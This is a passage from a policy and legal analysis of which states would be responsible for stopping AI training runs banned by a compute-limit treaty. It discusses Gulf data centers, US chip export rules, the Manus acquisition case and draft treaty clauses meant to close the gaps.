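| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III(1) | State C, and less plausibly States D, E and F | State E, if it controls the activity |

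This agreement makes practical sense because State C can give orders to everyone on the site, while State E has authority only over the company that owns the chips.

### How fast would the host have to act?

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI agreement. The data center has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed on 16-bit numbers.

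10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

The time available depends heavily on the number of chips and on where the treaty sets the limit:

| Chips used | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 6.9 hours | 29 days |

State C would have time to discover a suspicious run, investigate it and go to court if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if it were 10²⁴. The 24 hours' notice that the IAEA normally gives before visiting a declared laboratory would take up a third of a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 10,000 chips, and the same run on 100,000 chips would be over before the inspectors arrived.

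State C therefore needs most of its powers in advance. Its law has to require approval before a large run starts, because an order to report afterwards would come too late. Officials must be able to enter at any hour and order the operator to stop at once. The operator should be able to appeal, but the order must stay in force during the appeal, because the run would finish if a judge suspended the order for a week. Companies will dislike this, since a mistaken order could waste days of expensive computing. State C could offer a hearing within a day and compensation for mistakes.

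State C also needs staff who can interpret what they find. Some small countries may have land and cheap electricity for a data center but no official who has ever supervised a training run. International inspectors could do much of the technical work, and under the MIRI agreement they would have to approve large runs at the site. But inspectors can't force an operator to obey, so State C would still have to be ready to act on their findings within hours.

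### What can the host see and switch off?

Without the operator's help, State C can learn from its customs service how many chips came into the country and from the electricity supplier how much power the site uses. Neither can tell what the chips are computing. Chips use power both when they train a model and when they answer users' questions. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a banned run on a tenth of them would take three days and might hardly affect the electricity bill.

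The operator knows much more, because its software assigns chips to customers and can record how many chips each job uses and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the job's running time gives an estimate of the FLOP it used. A single job that occupies thousands of chips for days is also likely to be training. But the operator may keep these records in State F, and its local staff may do little more than replace broken parts. State C would then have to get the records from abroad with perhaps two days left.

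This problem is easiest to solve before the operator installs anything. State C can license the operator only if it keeps a local copy of the records and has a local manager with the power to stop any job. A host that skipped this step would struggle to show later that it had taken all necessary measures, even under a due-diligence standard.

State C can also cut off the electricity, and its police can shut down any backup generators. This remedy is crude because it stops every customer's work, including any that local banks and hospitals depend on. It may also fail to end the project. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a company that has sent the latest copy abroad can resume training from it there. State C would have done its duty, but another state would have to stop the project.

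Operators have legitimate reasons to resist close supervision. An official who can enter the computer halls or read the records might steal a model or a customer's data, and the security rules that protect the chips from intruders can also keep out the host state's inspectors. To get access, the host would have to negotiate with the operator and, in practice, with the government that controls the supply of chips.

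### The American-Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and several American companies are building a data center campus that shows how these roles can divide. The UAE and U.S. presidents unveiled it in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt data center as the start of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and says the Emirati AI company G42 leads a consortium with American partners.

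Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stargate UAE, the first phase of the project, will cost $30 billion. When the partners announced it in 2025, they planned for G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that it will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI models. If the UAE cut the power to stop a training run, it might therefore also shut down its own government's services.

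The UAE would answer for the campus under all the treaty formulas, because the campus is on its territory. Sheikh Tahnoun's position raises the question of when a government controls what a company does, which the chemical negotiators could not settle. The answer makes no difference in Abu Dhabi, but it could matter for chips that G42 owned in another country, where the UAE would have no duty based on territory.

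Ownership would be a poor test here, since investment flows in both directions. The UAE promised to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States as part of the deal. Emirati and other regional funds are also reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If responsibility followed ownership, each of these deals could change which state had to answer for a site. Under a place-based duty, the UAE answers for the campus in Abu Dhabi and the United States answers for the data centers on its own soil, regardless of who owns them.

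#### The American conditions

The United States has considerable influence over the campus because it controls the supply of chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. American export law applies to the first shipment and to later transfers inside the UAE.

A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 allows some recipients in the UAE to get advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

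| Approved recipient | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees |
| G42 and Core42, a company in the same group | Expires on 6 April 2027, unless the US government decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Covers their subsidiaries too |

The exemption applies only if the recipient and all end users are approved, and other American restrictions on dangerous uses and users remain in force. The United States also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), some Emirati companies had already adopted plans for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing chip diversion as conditions of earlier approvals.

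G42 and Core42 can avoid having to reapply if they "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Billions of dollars of chips are at stake, but the rule does not define this phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out, so it is unclear how to tell which country a company belongs to. *Barcelona Traction* would suggest reincorporating under American law, but the rule describes the approved American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", so G42 might also have to move its main office. The US government could also insist on American owners.

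According to the Federal Register, the United States applies its export licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China. Arms-control negotiators avoided such tests. They are easier to use in an export rule because the United States is deciding who may have American chips, and does not need to persuade another state to accept responsibility for the buyer. During the pipeline dispute of 1982, European governments objected to American rules that still applied to equipment once it was abroad, but the UAE has accepted similar rules because it wants the chips.

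These conditions mostly cover who gets and uses the chips, and they set no general limit on the size of a training run. Washington also gave up some oversight in July, and now expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the July change as a significant relaxation and says it is unclear what the United States got in return.

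If both countries joined an AI treaty with a place-based duty, the UAE, not the United States, would have to prevent banned runs at the campus. Yet the United States could stop the supply of new chips and give orders to OpenAI's and Oracle's head offices. The Emirati authorities could enter the building, but they might need American engineers to explain what they found there.

#### The campus in late 2026

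The UAE may import 500,000 advanced chips a year under the agreement, with 20 percent for G42, and received the first batch in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The quota is not part of the July rule. If the reported figure is right, G42's share for one year would be 100,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours at the speed in the earlier calculation, or sooner with newer chips.

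The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were due to start operating in 2026. In mid-November they were still "supposed to be live this year", according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026). *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The host government would know about a project of that size, but the campus's electricity use would reveal little about any particular computing job.

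War has changed the plans for the later phases. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters reported in September that the UAE would probably spread the rest of the project over several sites instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were also considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

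Spreading out the project would not change which state is responsible, since all the sites would be in the UAE. But it would make inspections harder, because inspectors would have to check more places and a company could divide a run among the sites if the connections were fast enough. A government that puts its military computers inside a mountain is also unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors there.

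### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

A host could also choose to give up some of its authority over a data center. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern data centers in the country. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* says the government hoped to attract foreign investors by assuring them that their data could stay under their home country's jurisdiction. Lawyers call such a site a "data embassy". It could be all or part of a data center, so different laws might apply within the same data center.

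The draft has three types of hub, which DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes. Under a place-based treaty duty, they would have the following consequences:

| Hub | Operator | Foreign law | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's law | Saudi Arabia and the foreign government |
| Extended | An authorized company or other body | The law of the foreign state that has the agreement with Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia, and arguably the foreign state |
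| Virtual | A local service provider | The law of the customer's home state, for the content it stores or runs there | Saudi Arabia |

Saudi Arabia would remain responsible in all three cases because the hubs would be on its territory. Even an ordinary embassy stands on the host's territory, and the host has agreed not to enter it without permission. The law firm Ashurst, in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, makes the common mistake of describing both ordinary embassies and data embassies as part of the foreign country's territory. Saudi Arabia could not use its own hub law to excuse breaking a treaty, and an agreement with one foreign government would not reduce its duties to the treaty's other parties.

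The Private Hub would create the worst conflict. Bird & Bird's *KSA* reports that these hubs would have extensive diplomatic privileges. If those privileges included an embassy's protection from entry, Saudi Arabia would have a duty to stop a banned training run but no right to go inside. The foreign government would also be responsible because it would control the hub, which works well if that government has joined the treaty. If it has not, Saudi Arabia would be the only responsible state and would have agreed to give up its means of stopping the run.

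For an Extended Hub, the foreign state's responsibility would depend on how much authority Saudi Arabia handed over. The US government reads the Chemical Weapons Convention to mean that places under a state's jurisdiction can "in certain cases" include another state's territory. The hub might qualify if the foreign state's law applied to everyone inside. The argument would be weaker if that law covered only data protection and contracts.

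Under the rules for Virtual Hubs, foreign authority could be narrow. According to Bird & Bird, courts in the customer's home state could order the operator to produce, disclose or preserve the customer's content. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, but could intervene if this threatened the kingdom's vital interests. Such orders would help investigators find out what had happened, but would not require the operator to stop training a model.

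CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* notes that Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft. A government that wanted both data embassies and an AI treaty could keep its right to inspect the chips and stop a computation, and let foreign law govern the rest. Investors would probably no longer find the arrangement attractive, since they want protection from the host's officials.

### The American threat against building abroad

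On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American technology companies that build data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax", because otherwise China would take the data centers. He gave no details of how the tax would work and had not yet told his own officials, according to Daly and Cooper's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) says the threat adds to the risks facing planned data centers worth $153 billion in the Gulf.

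The tax is hard to reconcile with the July rule, which made it easier for American companies to bring chips into the UAE. Without more details, nobody can tell whether it would apply to Stargate UAE, where an Emirati company is leading the construction and American companies are partners. A tax on "building" might not cover a company that only rents chips or operates someone else's data center.

Such a tax would be much less legally controversial than an order to a foreign subsidiary, because the United States could collect it from the parent company at home, without any authority over the site. With such a tax, a home state can influence where its companies put their chips even when no treaty requires it to.

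The effect on a future AI treaty could be good or bad. If American companies kept their chips at home, the state obliged to prevent a banned run would also have the most expertise. But companies from other countries could still build in the Gulf, and might buy the American companies' sites there. The host state would then still be responsible for those sites, but the United States would lose its influence over the people running them.

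### A host outside the treaty

The host-state rule fails if the host has not joined the treaty. If the United States joined an AI treaty and the UAE did not, the chemical convention's formula for places would not require any state to prevent a banned run at the Abu Dhabi campus, even if American companies operated every chip. The United States would be responsible only for a data center that its own government owned or ran.

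The Biological Weapons Convention's wording would probably add a duty for the United States only if the US government controlled the companies' work. US export rules let the government decide who may receive the chips, but that power falls short of directing what a company computes.

Nuclear law offers a more promising answer, since it requires most exports of nuclear material to go to places under safeguards. If an AI treaty had the same rule for chips, a country that wanted them would have to accept inspections even if it never joined. The exporting state would have a clear duty that it could carry out, because it can stop the chips before they leave. The MIRI agreement similarly includes a presumption against selling AI chips to states that have not joined.

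If a new AI treaty began with only a few members, companies looking for cheap electricity could build data centers in many countries outside it. An export rule would reach those countries only if all the important chip-making states applied it, and it couldn't stop the use of chips already there. Exporters could refuse to replace those chips as they wore out, but until then the owners could keep training models on them, and no treaty member would have to answer to the others for it.

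## Which state would answer for a training run by an overseas subsidiary?

If a company's overseas subsidiary trained a banned AI model, the state where the chips are would have to stop the training. In most cases, the state where the subsidiary's staff work would have to as well. The parent company's home state would have a much weaker duty, although the parent could probably cancel the run with a single message. If the staff and the chips were both in states outside the treaty, no state would have to stop the run.

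### Six versions of the run

In the earlier example, a parent company from State A owns a subsidiary from State B, and the subsidiary directs a training run on chips in State C. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on private activities. Each member state must then prevent banned runs on its territory, forbid anyone there to help with one elsewhere, and punish its own citizens who take part in one anywhere. Assume for now that the parent's head office does not help with the run.

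| Who trains, and where | State B's duty | State C's duty | How the run could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's own branch, on chips in State B | Prevent the run | None | State B fails to enforce its law |
| The subsidiary, on chips in State B | Prevent the run | None | State B fails to enforce its law |
| The subsidiary, on chips it rents in State C | Stop the staff from directing the run | Prevent the run | Each state has only half of the evidence |
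| The same, with State B outside the treaty | None | Prevent the run | State C cannot identify the customer in time |
| The same, with State C outside the treaty | Stop the staff from directing the run | None | The staff move to another state outside the treaty |
| The same, with both outside the treaty | None | None | No state has to stop it |

In every row, State A's only duty is to punish its own citizens who take part. State D, home of the company that owns the data center in State C, has at most the same duty, because private ownership of the site does not create duties for the owner's home state.

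Under this wording, the result is the same whether the company operates in State B through a branch or a subsidiary. State B can enter the building in either case, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover what a state's companies do abroad, whatever their legal form.

Remote rental is more complicated because the work happens in two places. Engineers in State B send the code and start the job, and chips in State C carry it out. State B could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the run takes place in State C, because the engineers would still be helping with a banned run from State B's territory, which State B must also forbid.

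The two governments may still fail to stop the training run. State C can find out that thousands of chips are in use, but the customer may be a company it doesn't know, renting through a reseller. State B can question the company but cannot count the chips. Unless they share what they know during the run, each may reasonably believe that nothing is wrong.

Remote working also helps State B, because the subsidiary can cancel the job from its own office if State B orders it to. The rule against enforcement on foreign soil doesn't prevent this, since State B is giving the order to a company in its own territory. State C might well object if State B's officials logged in to the data center and stopped the job themselves.

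If State C is outside the treaty, that order is the only measure any member must take against the run itself, and the subsidiary can escape it fairly easily. It could send its engineers to work from State F, which is also outside the treaty, and keep only a registered office in State B. Nobody in State B would then be directing the run or helping with it, so State B could argue that it had no activity on its territory to prevent. This would be harder for a chemical company, which would have to move a factory.

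### What must the parent's state do?

The difference between a branch and a subsidiary appears when the treaty uses other wording. The following table shows State A's duty to prevent a run in State B, again without any help from the head office:

| Wording | The parent's branch trains | A separate subsidiary trains |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | None over the company | None over the company |
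| Biological convention, Article IV, and Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III(1) | Arguable, because State A has jurisdiction over its own company | None, unless State A's government controls the work |
| MIRI agreement, Article IV | Arguable, because the parent is an "entity within its jurisdiction" | Probably none |

State A's obligations are therefore weakest when the parent company registers its office in State B as a legally separate subsidiary, because the arguments for holding State A responsible for a branch no longer apply.

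The ban on helping others fills part of this gap, probably more of it for AI than for chemical weapons. A subsidiary that trains a large model is likely to use its parent's code, data and money, and perhaps a model the parent has already partly trained. If the head office supplies any of these for a banned run, the help comes from State A's territory, so State A must prohibit it.

It would be hard to prove that the parent company helped with a banned run. A parent may give all its offices the same training software for ordinary work. Sending it counts as help only if someone at the head office knows what the subsidiary is planning, or perhaps should have known. The subsidiary may also have copied everything it needs long before anyone planned the run. If it has its own customers, it can pay for the chips itself.

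A parent company could exploit this by setting up a self-sufficient subsidiary and not asking about its training runs. As with a chemical plant abroad, State A would probably have no duty to intervene even if the parent's directors learned about the run and did nothing.

Duties on individual staff cover some of the remaining cases. An engineer has to decide how many chips a training run will use and for how long, and so can hardly claim not to know its size. By contrast, a chemist who makes one ingredient of a weapon may not know what the ingredient is for. If the engineer is a citizen of State A, the threat of prison at home could be a serious deterrent.

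But the subsidiary can give the job to an engineer from a state that has no such law, and that engineer need not move to State B. Punishment also comes late, because a run on 100,000 chips reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. The company then has a file it can copy, and convicting the engineer does not remove the copies.

### One run at four sites

A company can also make a banned run look legal by dividing it. Suppose four data centers in four states each do 4 × 10²³ FLOP of the same run:

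4 × (4 × 10²³) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run split equally among sites in four countries could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by 60 percent, even though each site did only 40 percent of what the limit allows. Each host state could truthfully report that it had found no computation above the limit on its territory.

The run is still banned if the treaty counts the whole computation, but it is hard to blame any particular host. On a strict reading, all four hosts have failed to prevent a banned activity, though none could have discovered it alone. On a due-diligence reading, a host is in breach only if it should have known about the other sites.

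International inspectors could add up the parts, because each would be large enough to need their approval under the MIRI agreement. If one of the four hosts had not joined, the inspectors would still find 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the other three, which is above the limit. If two had not joined, the inspectors would find 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below it. The company would therefore need to put only half of the work outside the treaty to stay under the limit.

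The sites could train the model in turn, each sending the file to the next, so they would not need very fast connections. Inspectors might catch the later stages under the MIRI agreement's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model, but only if they realized the model had arrived partly trained.

Dividing the run also weakens the case against individual staff. If each site has its own team, most of the engineers may know of only the 4 × 10²³ FLOP at their own site, while whoever planned the run knows the total. If a different subsidiary runs each site, that person may work for the parent. State A then has the best chance of discovering the combined run, although its duty to act is the weakest.

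### Chinese companies and rented chips

Companies already train models on rented chips abroad. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The Irish Times' version of the report, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), describes the aim as avoiding American chip restrictions.

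The companies lease data centers that non-Chinese firms own and operate, according to the Reuters article *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Financial Times relied on two anonymous sources for the companies' names, but the US government took the practice seriously enough to write a rule against it.

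If China and the host states belonged to a treaty with the chemical convention's wording, the host states would have to prevent a banned run, and China would have to stop engineers in China from directing it. If a company moved that work to a subsidiary in Singapore, China would only have to punish its own citizens involved and stop any help that still came from China.

#### Why renting was easier than buying

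Until November 2026, American law treated buying and renting chips very differently. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary generally could not receive advanced chips without a licence, because the requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the US government guidance that confirmed this.

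The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore need a licence to buy a chip but not to rent the same chip from a nearby data center.

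The American government was slow to deal with this. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). A rule published that month required applicants for some chip licences to list their remote users from China and seven other places, including users whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of them (Federal Register, 2026).

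#### The American rule on remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a much broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence. Data centers that already had such customers were given until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

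The rule addresses training runs divided among data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance" applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones combined. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Four sites working on one run at the same time would probably meet that definition, but it is less clear whether four sites that only passed a file from one to the next would.

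The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each of these chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the data center example, together they would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Chinese customers could stay just below the American threshold and still complete a run that the MIRI agreement would ban, because the American rule limits how much computing power they can use at once rather than the total used in a training run.

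Whether the rule applies also depends on the customer's parent company. An American company's subsidiary could carry out the same run on the same chips without needing the remote-access licence. This makes sense for a rule aimed at China, but it means the rule does not limit dangerous training in general.

The United States claims authority over computing in other countries on two grounds that European governments rejected in the pipeline dispute: the American technology in the equipment and the nationality of a company's parent. Suppliers and data centers bear the legal duty, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also puts pressure on host governments. It warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

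Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In effect, the United States is pressing host states to police foreign customers, as a place-based treaty would require, but those states have not agreed to do so, and the rule places no duty on China.

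### When ownership and control give different answers

A rule based on the parent company needs a way to decide who the parent is. Suppose a company from State A holds 60 percent of the shares in a holding company, which in turn holds 60 percent of the subsidiary that directs the run. All the shares carry equal votes. The parent's economic share of the subsidiary is:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36 percent

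Other investors are entitled to 64 percent of the subsidiary's earnings. The holding company's minority shareholders have 24 percent through their stake in it, and the subsidiary's direct minority shareholders have the other 40 percent. But the parent can choose the holding company's board, which can choose the subsidiary's board, so the parent can normally decide whether the run goes ahead.

If the treaty makes a state responsible for subsidiaries in which its companies hold more than half of the economic interest, State A is not responsible, and perhaps no state is if the other investors come from several countries. If the treaty makes a state responsible for subsidiaries that its companies control, State A is responsible. Adding another holding company with the same 60 percent stake would reduce the parent's economic share to 21.6 percent, but the parent would keep control.

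An investor with 70 percent of the economic interest may also hold only non-voting shares and be unable to appoint any directors. Under the ownership test, its home state would be responsible for the training run even though the investor could not have stopped it.

A test based on control fits the purpose of a treaty better than one based on ownership, because it identifies the company that can order the training run. It is also harder to apply, because an inspector can calculate ownership from a share register, but control may depend on a private contract or an agreement between shareholders. The US rule on remote access requires data centers to check their customers for any direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons from the listed countries, so they have to investigate both.

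### Who had authority over Manus?

The case of Manus, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as research with little human help, shows how far governments may disagree about which country an AI company belongs to. A Beijing company founded in April 2022 reportedly developed the early version. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* says the company's founders set up Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. in Singapore around 2023 and moved their headquarters and core team there in mid-2025.

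On 29 December 2025, Manus, on paper a Singaporean company, announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press reports valued the acquisition at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*, Manus's Singapore company would have kept its Singaporean nationality after the sale.

On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. The one-line order gave no reasons beyond "laws and regulations" (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). China acted under its rules on the security review of foreign investment, which also cover indirect investment in China. Its commerce ministry had earlier mentioned controls on exports, data and outbound investment, but Chambers found no public decision that any of these applied.

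The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company. O'Melveny, an American law firm, takes this as a sign that China looked past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) likewise concludes that the place where engineers developed the technology mattered more than the company's current home. Both are plausible readings of a very short text. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* treated China's jurisdiction as an open question when the order came out.

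The other two governments made narrower claims:

| Government | What it claimed authority over | Link |
|---|---|---|
| China | The foreign purchase of the Manus "project" | The technology and team came from China |
| United States | A $75 million investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm | The investor was American, and Manus might count as Chinese |
| Singapore | No public claim over the deal | The company was in Singapore |

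The American claim came first. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* reports that Benchmark's April 2025 investment in Manus led the US Treasury to investigate whether it had breached American limits on investment in sensitive technology. Those limits bind American investors, so the Treasury did not need authority over Manus itself.

Singapore did not comment until July 2026. Chee Hong Tat, one of its ministers, then said that China's intervention had not violated Singapore's laws and that Singapore respected both Chinese and American security concerns, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026). Britain and France had reacted very differently to American orders in the pipeline dispute.

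China did not need to send officials to Singapore because, as Morgan Lewis points out, a government in its position can put pressure on the buyer's business in China and on the founders' personal ties there. BISI reports that Chinese officials summoned two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. Chambers is more cautious, because the original newspaper report described official advice rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter. If BISI's account is right, pressure on individuals can work even after their company has moved, at least while they still travel home.

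If Manus had trained a banned model in Singapore under Meta's ownership, a treaty based on the Chemical Weapons Convention would have made Singapore responsible for stopping it. The United States would have had to deal with any help from Meta's head office and any involvement by American citizens, and China would have had to deal with any involvement by Chinese citizens. Yet China was the only one of the three governments that had ordered the company to do anything, and no treaty required China to act.

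One clear advantage of China's approach is that a company cannot change where its technology came from by registering elsewhere. But the approach would be difficult to turn into a duty, because China would have to answer for engineers who had left the country, at a site its inspectors could not enter. There is also no obvious point at which a company that keeps hiring and rewriting its software stops being Chinese.

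The order also concerned who could buy Manus rather than what it could train, and a sale moves more slowly than a training run. The order came four months after the deal was announced, and the separation was still under way in August, when Manus told users it would delete some of their data. A state that took this long to act against a training run would be far too late to stop it.

The two governments' claims may also reinforce each other. Morgan Lewis argues that American regulators could treat China's power to undo the deal as evidence that a company like Manus is still Chinese even after it has moved, which could bring its American investors back under the American limits. The United States has looked past where a company is incorporated before, when it forced a sale of TikTok's American business because of Chinese control of ByteDance, whose ultimate parent is a Cayman Islands company.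 But TikTok's users and operations in the United States gave the government a much stronger territorial link in that case.

On 8 October 2026, Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced that it had raised more than $500 million and was independent again. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as lead investors and the Chinese technology company Tencent as a participant. In June, Manus was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a stock listing in Hong Kong. If it formed one, China could regulate the joint venture on the ordinary ground of nationality, without relying on where the technology came from.

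## What wording would close the gaps, and what would it cost?

The wording that leaves the fewest gaps makes the state where the chips are located responsible for stopping a banned training run, and obliges the home states of the companies involved to step in if that state does not. The main drawback is that governments would have to accept more foreign influence over companies on their own soil. No wording can bind a state that has not joined, although members can make it harder for companies to work there.

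Suppose again that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Negotiators could write a separate clause for each kind of link between a state and a run.

### The state where the chips are

> Each State Party shall prohibit and prevent any banned training run, or any part of one, on chips in its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns the chips or directs the run. It shall also forbid anyone in its territory to direct, fund or supply such a run elsewhere.

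This wording follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a few fixes. "Any part of one" covers a run that a company splits among data centers in several countries. "Or control" covers a data center in occupied territory, which the MIRI agreement leaves out. The second sentence applies to engineers in State B who rent chips in State C.

The clause requires little of most governments, but host states need a licensing system, trained staff and the power to stop a run within hours. It also has no effect on chips in a state outside the treaty.

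### The company's home state

> Each State Party shall prohibit any company formed under its law, or with its main office in its territory, from carrying out, directing or knowingly hosting a banned training run anywhere, including through a branch.

This would close the gap that the Chemical Weapons Convention left for companies acting abroad. Britain has already closed that gap in its own chemical weapons law.

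The wording refers to the main office because a company can easily register in a state with weak laws and keep its managers where they are. Some companies would then have two home states. Dahlitz describes a similar combination in the Security Council's embargo on Iraq, which made each state responsible for aircraft on its own register and for aircraft whose operator had its principal place of business in that state's territory.

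A subsidiary with its registration and its managers abroad would still be outside the parent's home state's duty.

### The controlling parent's home state

> Each State Party shall require every such company to use its control over any other company, wherever formed, to prevent banned training runs, and to report any that it learns of. A company controls another if it can, alone or under an agreement with others, appoint most of the directors or decide which training runs take place.

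The duty is on the parent, so State A would be giving orders only to its own company. The definition covers a parent that controls the subsidiary through a holding company, even if its economic share is below half, and partners who run a joint venture together. It leaves out an investor who can only veto decisions, because otherwise a dozen states could be responsible for one training run.

The reporting duty deals with a parent company that knows about a training run and does nothing. It adapts a suggestion by Dahlitz, who wanted arms-control treaties to require companies to tell the authorities about any violation they learned of. A parent company might respond by deliberately staying ignorant, so the treaty should also require it to keep a list of its group's large training runs.

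Of all the clauses, this one would be the hardest to apply, and after the pipeline dispute it would also meet the most resistance.

### Work that a government pays for or controls

> Each State Party shall declare any large training run, anywhere, that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that anyone carries out on its behalf, and shall ensure that the run stays within the limit.

The list of links comes from the Additional Protocol, which only requires states to declare such research, so the duty to keep it within a limit is new. The clause would stop a defence ministry from paying a private laboratory abroad to do what the ministry may not do itself.

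"Specifically authorizes" would again burden states that license private work more than states that ignore it, but this would matter less for AI if every host had to approve large runs anyway. "Funds" is harder to fix. A government investment fund that owns 1 percent of an AI company arguably helps fund everything the company trains. But if the clause covered only money for a particular run, governments could avoid it by giving general grants. A reasonable compromise would be to count general funding only when the government also has a say in what the company trains.

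### Handing over chips and model weights

> The exporting State Party shall remain responsible for advanced chips until the importing state confirms that they have reached a declared data center. It shall not allow their export to any state that does not accept inspections of them.

In the nuclear system, responsibility passes to the importing state no later than when the material arrives. Under this wording, it would pass only when the importing state confirms the delivery, so an exporter would have a strong reason to find out what happened to a missing container. Exporters could shift some of the risk to their customers. According to Dahlitz, French customs generally held a deposit on arms sales until the exporter proved that the goods had arrived and had not been re-exported. A deposit on chips would tie up a lot of money, but it would make diversion much less profitable.

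Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, need a different rule because sending a file leaves the original where it was:

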